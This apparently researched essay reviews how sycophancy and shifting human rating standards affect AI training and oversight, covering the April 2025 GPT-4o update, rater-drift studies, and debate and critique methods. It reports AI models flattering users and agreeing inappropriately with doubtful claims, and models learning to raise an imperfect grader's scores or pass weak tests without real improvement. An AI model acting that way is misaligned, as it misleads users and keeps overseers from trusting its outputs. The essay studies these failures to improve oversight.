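In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

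OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked helpful alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

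Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, so OpenAI released it. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the model. The update had trained the model to win the same kind of approval, so the trial was unlikely to show that the approval was undeserved.

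This episode is better evidence than the reading experiment that ratings can cause problems in a real product, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison with a version trained without the user ratings. The problem also soon became apparent, and user feedback was among the signals that led the company to withdraw the update.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people rate sycophantic advice. In one experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses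 about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

The difference in quality ratings was only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but training can amplify a small preference if it is consistent. People who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic chatbot were also surer they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. When these users rate the conversation, the chatbot has already influenced the opinion they base their rating on. A rater with no stake in the conflict might judge the same advice more harshly.

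Even so, a company can collect ratings like these without training its models to flatter. Anthropic's users also gave a thumbs up more often to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, but one of the company's reward models didn't favor such answers much when researchers tested it.

### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Companies also use people's votes to compare finished models. Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a score. A model can therefore climb by writing longer answers with more headings and lists, if voters like those features, even when the content is no better. Since 2024 the site has offered rankings that adjust for style by adding a term to the formula:

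P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + w × s)

Here s is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's answer is, and w is the weight voters give to that difference. The site estimates w and the models' scores together from the votes. The full version has separate terms for length, headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose voters choose model A over model B 60 percent of the time, but A usually writes longer answers, and the votes split evenly when the answers are equally long. Under the plain formula, A leads by 0.41, or about 70 points on the leaderboard's scale. The adjusted formula attributes the whole lead to length, so the two models tie.

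This could be unfair to A if its longer answers cover something B leaves out, because the formula doesn't distinguish useful paragraphs from padding. The terms for length and formatting also don't correct for other cues, such as an assertive tone or agreement with the user. The adjustment doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on them will still favor length unless its developers make a similar correction.

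### How newer models fare

By 2026, models differed greatly in how readily they agreed with claims they should have challenged. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to draw them into agreeing with doubtful claims. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent across models, so severe sycophancy isn't inevitable.

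On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of those from users who seemed open to it. In the human comparisons, raters also preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Models may have learned from ratings to give in to such users, but this similarity doesn't prove it, because the test doesn't show how each company trained its models.

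A model may also behave worse in a product than in a simple test. When the researchers put a short description of the user before the message, as a chatbot with a memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose for all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers used fictional users and messages meant to provoke agreement, so these figures don't measure how often models agree inappropriately in ordinary conversations.

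Replacing human raters with AI ones may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 desirable values, such as empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid awkward corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed such instructions. The Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the judge's instructions favored the opposite of each value.

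The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results. But when a company's grading instructions count disagreement as unkind, an AI judge may reward flattery even if no human rater prefers it.

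## Whether raters' standards drift, and what that does to trained models

A model can learn to exploit raters even if their standards never change. If the standards do change, a company that collects new ratings every few months may also be training each model toward a slightly different target. Researchers use "drift" to mean a change over time in how the same person or group judges the same thing. To detect it, they have to ask people to judge something again.

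### Rating the same research idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every participant rated six ideas from an AI system and one human idea taken from a recent paper in their field. The human idea was the same both times, and participants didn't know it would be repeated. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, such as originality and clarity.

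Many participants scored the same idea differently the second time. The reliability of the overall score was 0.586, on a measure that reaches 1 when everyone repeats their score exactly. A person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than ordinary variation. The repeated idea scored an average of 0.44 points higher in the second round, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 1.01, so the evidence that judgments moved in one direction is weak.

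The researchers also estimated how much each criterion counted toward the overall score, and these weights didn't change significantly. If the rise in scores was real, participants had probably become more lenient without changing their idea of what makes research good. But a modest change in weights might not be detectable with 63 participants.

Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to match the first-round ratings and used it to pick six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first, which would normally count as progress. But after the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower than the first, a difference that could be chance.

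This correction is imprecise because it depends on a single idea per person. The corrected result could plausibly be anywhere from −0.77 to 0.45, so a true gain of 0.29 is still possible. The correction also assumes that whatever raised the score of the human idea raised the scores of the AI ideas equally. If reading AI ideas made the human one look better by comparison, the subtraction would hide a real improvement. But without the repeated idea, the team would have reported a gain without being able to tell whether the ideas had improved or the judges had become more lenient.

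Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the change to AI, and their study couldn't have shown that AI caused it, because every participant read AI-generated ideas. The time between rounds, the order of the ideas and the participants' seniority didn't explain the change. Participants may have become more familiar with the rating form, read new papers or adjusted their expectations after seeing the AI ideas, and only the last would be an effect of AI.

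### Unstable choices and the models trained on them

People's judgments also vary when they aren't judging anything made by AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They analyzed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons between patients who differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session.

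When people saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. General leniency can't explain this, because someone who feels more generous toward every patient still has to choose between two of them. A different choice must come from random variation or from a change in how much each feature counts.

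The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the models from different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some people relied increasingly on the one feature they considered most important, perhaps because they were getting tired or working out what they believed. Others kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one from session to session.

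This instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the most stable group. For the least stable group, models trained on one session also made more errors the further ahead they had to predict, in three of the four sessions tested. Training one model on everyone's choices, as is usual for reward models, narrowed the gap to 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group than the individual models did.

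Keswani and colleagues ask which preference a model should follow when someone's earlier and later choices conflict. The answer depends on why the person changed, which can't be determined from the choices alone. The later choices are the better guide if the person has thought harder about what matters, but the earlier ones are better if the person got tired and began to ignore most of the information.

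### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Some raters may have no stable opinion to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases in which the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another, rating the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, gave 100 to a request for help tampering with a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When two requests had the same meaning, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17 percent of cases.

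Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors weren't symmetrical, which weakens the usual defense of such data, that random errors cancel out when many people rate the same thing. The less consistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also haven't tested whether leaving out the inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

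In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount. Answers can vary without any influence from AI, so a difference between two rounds of ratings is weak evidence that AI has changed anyone's standards.

People may not remember which answer they preferred. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people read pairs of AI answers and choose the better one. In a fifth of the trials, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91 percent of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then defended the other answer, which said Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

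The second page didn't show both answers, so participants had to rely on memory, and people can forget a choice they made for good reasons. Raters asked why they preferred an answer may also give reasons that had nothing to do with the choice, so their explanations are a poor way to check whether standards have changed.

Wu also tested how bad data affects reward models by reversing some of the choices in Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. Reversing 16 percent of the choices halved the typical gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a small model, while a larger model needed 33 percent for the same effect. But the damage barely showed in the usual measure, accuracy, which is how often the reward model picks the preferred answer. It fell by less than one percentage point when 10 percent of the choices were reversed. Reversals did the most harm in close calls, where real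 raters are probably least sure.

When half of the choices were reversed, the correlation between the smaller reward model's scores and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Raters who become careless could therefore push a model toward longer answers even if they have no preference about length.

These reversals were artificial, and a shared change in standards might be even harder to spot. If all raters gave more weight to polish, their choices would still follow a consistent rule. A reward model could learn the new rule and predict new ratings from the same people as accurately as before.

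### Criteria that change during grading

Raters may also discover what they want only by seeing what a model produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine professionals who build products with language models used a tool for writing automated tests. They graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets and listed the criteria for a good result. Although they needed criteria to grade the attempts, grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift.

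Some participants became stricter, adding criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected. Others adapted their criteria to what the model did. Two participants first rejected any result that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more results, they wanted to accept those whose items were mostly proper nouns.

In those two cases, seeing AI output led people to relax a standard. But the change happened within one session, for one task, and the original rule may have been needlessly strict. Teachers similarly revise their grading rules as they find out which mistakes students make. The study had no group that graded human work, so it can't show whether people are more lenient with AI output than with human work.

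One participant said twice that they had given a bad grade to a result they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Consistent ratings therefore don't prove that a rater's standard has stayed the same. Shankar and colleagues also doubt that more time would settle people's criteria, because these depended on the results people saw. A new model makes different mistakes, so people may have to revise their criteria again.

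Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, treat such revision as a normal part of the work and try to make it orderly. In their system, a developer who marks an answer as wrong also writes a short reason. The system then suggests similar cases for the developer to label, saves all the cases and uses them to test each new version of the model's instructions. In a comparison with 16 people, the system led to more detailed instructions and larger test sets than a simpler tool did. The saved reasons could also help developers notice a slipping standard, since a developer who wants to relax a rule can see why they adopted it.

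### People who know they are training an AI

Training an AI can change how people judge. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both players with nothing. Some participants were told that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their behavior to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training.

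The participants later played again after learning that their choices would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained one before kept behaving as they had then. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts ranged from $1 to $6.

This is unusual evidence that contact with AI training can change a threshold and that the change can outlast its original reason. But participants became stricter, and they were judging offers of money, not arguments. The cause is also uncertain. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports that people rejected unfair offers because they wanted to teach the AI what was fair. The university's account is more cautious because the researchers didn't ask about motives. Kool suggested the experiment may simply have brought out people's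 natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair.

The same person might rate the same response differently as a paid annotator who knows the ratings will train a model than as a user who clicks a thumbs-up button without thinking about training. A company that switched from one kind of rating to the other could mistake that difference for a change in public standards.

### AI in the rating process

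AI can also influence human ratings directly, without changing anyone's standards. Raters can ask a chatbot for the answer, or their employer can show them an AI suggestion before they decide.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers about AI use by online workers. Of the 100 who had hired such workers to write free-text responses, 44 had noticed responses that appeared to come from AI. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 percent of workers used language models to produce text. It also cites a later study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit people, said they used AI for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

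These figures are about writing, so we can't use them to estimate how many people use AI to choose between two answers. A worker has less reason to use AI for a choice that takes one click, but researchers would also find it harder to notice. Researchers who had spotted AI use most often relied on suspiciously fast work and a typical AI writing style, and they can't check writing style when a worker only clicks.

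Some projects address AI use in their instructions to annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes preference data for reward models from both people and AI judges. The human annotators' guidelines included sentences about using language models, which the team removed before giving the guidelines to the AI judges. If human annotators consult models, their agreement with AI judges is weaker evidence that the labels are sound than it would be if they worked on their own.

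Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how AI suggestions affect human labels. In a preregistered experiment, 410 online workers marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations on topics such as vaccines. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The suggestions didn't save time, but in most conditions they made people more confident. People often adopted them, so the majority labels from workers who saw suggestions differed significantly from those of workers who had no help.

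Researchers often treat the majority's labels as the correct answers when they test a model. In tests by Schroeder and colleagues, models scored significantly higher against labels from workers who had seen AI suggestions than against labels from unaided workers. A developer who used the assisted labels could mistake workers' agreement with the AI suggestions for evidence that a model matches people's own judgments.

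The suggestions may have improved some labels, since these excerpts had several reasonable labels and there was no independent answer key. Workers with AI help also passed simple checks of understanding as often as the others. Schroeder and colleagues didn't retest workers without the suggestions, so the experiment shows that AI influenced particular labels but doesn't show a lasting change in standards.

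*The LLM Effect* (2024) offers a little evidence that people get used to such suggestions. It reports that annotators who at first questioned a model's labels grew more comfortable with them over time. But the group with AI help had only two annotators, and they may have been right to relax, because they found many of the labels matched their own thinking.

### How a change in weights could reach a model

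An example with invented numbers can show how a change in raters' standards would get into a model. Suppose a sound but plain answer scores 0.8 for evidence and 0.3 for polish, and a weak but polished answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. As before, a rater's overall score for each answer is a weighted average of its evidence and polish scores. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to 10 times the difference between the overall scores, then gives the probability that the rater chooses one answer over the other.

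| Weight on polish | Score of sound answer | Score of weak answer | Difference × 10 | Raters who prefer the sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.6 | 35% |

The majority now prefers the weak answer, although neither answer has changed. A reward model fitted to the old choices would score the sound answer 1.2 higher than the weak one, and training would encourage answers like it. One fitted to the new choices would score the weak answer 0.6 higher, and training would encourage polish at the expense of evidence. The preference reverses when the weight on polish passes one third.

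General leniency, by contrast, would not affect comparisons between answers, because it would raise both scores equally. If raters added 0.1 to every score, the sound answer would get 0.80 and the weak one 0.68. The difference would still be 0.12, so 77 percent would still prefer the sound answer.

A change in raters' leniency doesn't cancel out when they approve or reject each answer separately, as with a thumbs-up button. With the original weights and a threshold of 0.65, raters approve the sound answer and reject the weak one. If the threshold falls to 0.55, they approve both, and the developer can no longer tell from their ratings which is better. The same problem arises when a supervisor decides whether an AI's work is good enough to use. The rise that Zhang and colleagues may have found looks like leniency, so it would matter more for approvals than for comparisons.

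The change in weights would also have to be widespread. If a quarter of raters moved from 0.2 to 0.4 and the rest did not, about two thirds of choices would still favor the sound answer. About 65 percent of raters would have to change before most choices favored the weak one. A developer who pools many raters therefore has some protection against a change that affects only heavy users of AI, unless most of the raters are heavy users.

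This becomes a loop only if the new model's polished answers raise the weight that people give to polish. Glickman and Sharot found that people can absorb an AI's biases in simpler tasks, but nobody has measured this step for arguments. Even if it happens, how far the weight rises depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.05 after the first new model. If each later rise is half as large as the one before, the weight will level off at 0.3, and 57 percent of raters will still prefer the sound answer. If each rise is 90 percent as large as the one before, the weight will pass one third after the third new model and keep climbing toward 0.7.

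### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar loop for beliefs. It suggests that people and AI systems that keep learning from each other could settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each participant makes a new, imperfect measurement. The AI combines its own measurements with the people's estimates, and the people combine theirs with the AI's. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own opinions twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident estimates.

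The outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂). The group becomes stuck on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks each time opinions pass from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both levels of trust at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so the influence of repeated opinions fades, new evidence accumulates, and everyone approaches the truth. If both levels of trust are 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so the influence of repeated opinions grows faster than that of new evidence, and early errors become permanent.

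Qiu and colleagues point out that trust in each individual opinion usually falls as a group gets larger, so even a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users won't necessarily exceed the limit. They also mention forces outside their model that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people. For example, a system that learns mathematics from computer-checked proofs is corrected by the checker, which people's opinions can't affect.

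The people in this model never change how they evaluate evidence, since their trust in the AI stays fixed. They end up with false beliefs because they apply the same rule to information that has become circular. The model could describe a change in standards if the unknown number were how much weight polish deserves. People would then need their own experience to correct them, such as finding out that well-written answers had misled them. They rarely find this out on many political and moral questions, so experience would do less to counter the circular information there.

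Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions about topics such as population decline. Another copy played an authority that summarized the group's opinions and reported back to the group. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and real people may be less compliant and have other sources of information.

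The researchers also studied WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with OpenAI's models over roughly a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. They then checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test.

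Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, version changes appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically clear. They call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might, for instance, attract people who want to do different things with it.

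Even a real loss of variety wouldn't show that standards had fallen, because people who write about fewer moral and political ideas may judge arguments about those ideas as carefully as ever. To test whether standards change, researchers could measure how often users ask for evidence or challenge the model's reasons before and after each new version's release.

### Training on preferences that change

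Some technical methods let a reward model change along with its raters. Son, Bogunovic and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which an answer's score can depend on the date. Their method gives less weight to older comparisons:

weight of a comparison = γ^age

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and age is in months, a comparison from a year ago counts 28 percent as much as one made today. The researchers tested the method by building artificial changes into existing datasets. When preferences changed, models trained this way did better than models trained with methods that ignore time, and they did no worse when preferences stayed the same.

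The method works well if newer judgments are better, for example because raters have learned that chatbots can invent citations. But if raters have started to overvalue polish, the newest judgments are the worst, and the method will train the model on them sooner. In the worked example, it would speed up the move from 77 to 35 percent.

Keswani and colleagues argue that giving more weight to recent choices suits people who have changed their minds for good reasons, while methods that tolerate errors suit random variation. Neither method would catch a change for the worse that raters share, because their ratings would look consistent and up to date. A developer would need to compare the ratings with something other than more ratings, such as answers that experts or computer programs have checked.

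Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round of ratings and reporting how reliably people score them. A company could do this by mixing old pairs of answers into its raters' work, with one answer in each pair plain and correct and the other polished and wrong. If the same raters choose the wrong answer more often than they did a year earlier, their standards or attention has slipped. A single pair would be too noisy, as the Duke study showed, so the company would need many. To tell whether AI caused the decline, it would also need a comparison group of raters who had used little AI.

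## How far training and oversight still depend on human judgment

A change in how people judge arguments can affect a model only where human judgment enters its training or supervision. In 2026 developers train models on several kinds of signal. People influence all of them, but an ordinary user's standards affect thumbs-up ratings far more than they affect a proof checker's results.

### Where people come into training

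Software can often grade mathematics and code. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes how tests or known answers let developers reward correct work cheaply and reliably. Code that fails its tests earns no reward, however convincing its comments are. But people choose the tests, and a model can pass weak ones with bad code, as happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues that even if AI did all the safety research that ends in a measurable score, researchers would still have to decide which scores were worth raising.

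Developers can also have a model compare answers using written principles. Anthropic uses such a document, called a constitution, to train Claude. According to its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the latest version explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

Human judgment enters this kind of training through the people who write the principles, who build in some of their own preferences, and through the judging model, which interprets words such as "harmful" using the human writing it learned from (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). A shift in public standards would probably take a while to affect the training, because the principles stay the same until somebody edits them and the judging model keeps applying what it learned until the company replaces it. In a variation called Collective Constitutional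 AI, an outside group that represents the public chooses the principles, so the public's standards are included by design.

When no program can grade the work, developers can ask experts to grade it. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers may collect a few detailed assessments, or a rubric of what to reward, and have a model grade everything else.

| Source of training signal | Where people's judgment enters | How a shift in public standards could reach the model |
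|---|---|---|
| Tests and proofs | Choosing problems and writing tests | Hardly at all, unless people settle for weaker tests |
| AI feedback based on written principles | Writing the principles, and the text the judging model learned from | Slowly, through new principles or a newer judging model |
| Experts and rubrics | Experts' assessments | Through changes in the experts' own standards |
| Paid comparisons | Raters' choices | Through raters who use AI in daily life |
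| User ratings | Users' clicks | Directly |

The effect depends on how a company combines these signals. Even a minor signal can cause problems, as OpenAI thinks users' ratings did in the GPT-4o update.

### Tasks that no program can check

A proof checker will reject a flawed proof even if every rater finds it elegant. No comparable check exists for a short story, a diplomatic proposal or an argument in moral philosophy, so a grader's mistakes can go straight into training.

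Ye and Benton trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, and a grader about as capable as the model in training assigned the rewards. At first, both the grader's and the expert's scores rose. Within a few hundred training steps, the expert's scores began to fall because the models had learned to raise the grader's scores with changes that the expert didn't rate highly.

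Even when the researchers stopped training at the best point, the stories improved only 8 percent as much as they did with the expert's own scores, and the experiment plans improved 39 percent as much. Rubrics based on the expert's assessments raised the figure for stories to as much as 35 percent but didn't help with the plans. Retraining the grader on the expert's full written reasoning worked better. It achieved about 80 percent of the possible gain for stories with as little as a twentieth of the expert assessments, and all of the gain for plans with a tenth of them.

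If these methods work as well with human experts, a few people could guide a lot of training. Models would then be less affected by a shift in the public's standards, but a shift among those few experts would matter more. The experiment couldn't measure how much more, because its expert was a fixed model whose standards couldn't change between rounds as a person's might.

Another way to save on human labor is to use many AI judgments and correct them with a few human ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, develop methods for this. In simplified form, the correction is:

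corrected preference = AI's preference on all pairs − (AI's preference − people's preference on the pairs that both judged)

Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 70 percent of a large set of pairs. In a smaller set that people have also judged, the AI prefers the longer answer in 68 percent of pairs and people prefer it in 55 percent. The AI's bias is therefore 13 points, and subtracting that from 70 gives a corrected figure of 57 percent. Xia and colleagues found that methods like this worked better than mixing human and AI labels.

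The correction treats human judgments as the truth. If people's preference for longer answers rose from 55 to 65 percent, the estimated bias would shrink to 3 points and the corrected figure would rise to 67 percent. A company could therefore use AI for nearly all of its labels and still pass on a change in human standards.

### When a change in ratings is an error

Whether a company should resist such drift depends on why it asks people for ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. Coyne doesn't discuss drift, but each role implies a different view of it.

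In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an early use of RLHF, raters were expected to judge as the researchers would. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they generally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Under this arrangement, if a rater's standards drift from the designers', the change counts as a mistake that the designers can overrule, even if the new standard is better.

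Raters' judgments may serve as evidence about a fact, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine. That evidence gets worse if raters become more willing to accept confident wrong answers, and better if they learn that chatbots invent citations and start checking them. Only comparing their judgments with the correct answers can show which has happened.

Raters may also provide evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs. Communities change their minds, so ratings ought to change with them. If a company kept using ratings from 2022, they might not reflect what people find offensive now.

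Raters can also have authority, meaning that their decision counts even if the designers disagree with it. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature" that might decide, for example, whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. There is a correct answer about who won, but Coyne thinks a representative group should decide how the model handles the question. A later group could reach a different decision without either group being mistaken.

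This becomes harder if chatbots caused the public's standards to change. Coyne argues that raters' authority depends on their independence, so they have none if the designers select them for agreement or overrule them when they differ. A public that had learned mainly from the company's products what a good argument looks like would also be less independent, even though nobody had picked its members. But people also learn standards from schools and newspapers without losing the right to decide public questions. It may matter more whether people would still endorse their new standards if they knew how they had acquired them.

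Ratings of arguments usually mix these roles. A "helpfulness" score may combine accuracy, which raters can misjudge, with tone, on which Coyne thinks designers are entitled to their own preferences. Coyne recommends rating such qualities separately, with different raters and checks for each. A developer could then see whether raters had begun to accept more false claims or had only come to like a friendlier tone.

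Clearer instructions for raters would help too. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this part of the instructions didn't say by whose standard. A rater who first tried to guess what OpenAI wanted and later gave a personal opinion would seem to have changed their standards, even though only their understanding of the job had changed.

### Help that makes people better judges

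AI can also help people judge its answers. Researchers call it human–AI complementarity when people and AI together do better than either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People or an AI fact-checker had to classify 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models as accurate or not. The AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of up to 50 attempts that reached the same verdict.

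The AI was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences, and individual online workers were right about 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the majority vote of several workers was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, with people deciding only about 15 percent of the cases.

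The researchers then showed groups of workers different parts of the AI's output for sentences on which it had low confidence. Workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict together were right in about 85 percent of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 71.3 percent for workers without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided workers where the AI was wrong, so they gained little overall. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance.

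Workers who saw only search results and quotations did better. Their accuracy was 79.3 percent where the AI was right and 64.0 percent where it was wrong, compared with 71.3 and 61.5 percent for unaided workers. The difference where the AI was wrong could be due to chance, but the evidence at least did not make workers less accurate. Kim and colleagues had likewise found that sources were better than explanations at keeping people from accepting wrong answers.

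In a new round, workers who were given quotations raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual workers from the same pool judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1 percent at the start. By then, quotations no longer made a clear difference, and workers were less accurate when they saw the AI's full output and its confidence than when they had no help.

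A company that tested an assistant once and kept using it could therefore make its raters worse at judging. The workers' improvement also suggests that raters' judgment can get better over time, although less accurate workers may have dropped out of the pool.

### Debate and critique

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that the truth is easier to argue for convincingly than a falsehood, which would let people supervise models that know more than they do. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version in which workers saw one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Seeing both arguments didn't mislead workers when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the verdict was right. Jain and colleagues suggest that the workers may have ignored the arguments.

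Jain and colleagues report that earlier results were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In critique, a model points out flaws in another model's work. OpenAI's CriticGPT did this better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

The comparison group also affects how good debate looks. In some studies that favored debate, the alternative was a single AI consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would do no better than guessing. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) used a harder comparison, a consultant that gives its best answer. They knew of no published test in which people judging with an oversight method had outperformed people who consulted a leading model of this kind.

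In the first experiment, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each choice. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, people who only discussed the questions with it 69 percent, and people who also read the arguments 73 percent. The last group wasn't clearly less accurate than the model, but there was no sign that people improved on its accuracy.

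The main experiment gave judges more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. People with this guidance were right 73 percent of the time and people without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

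After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it, including one who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Experts later reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

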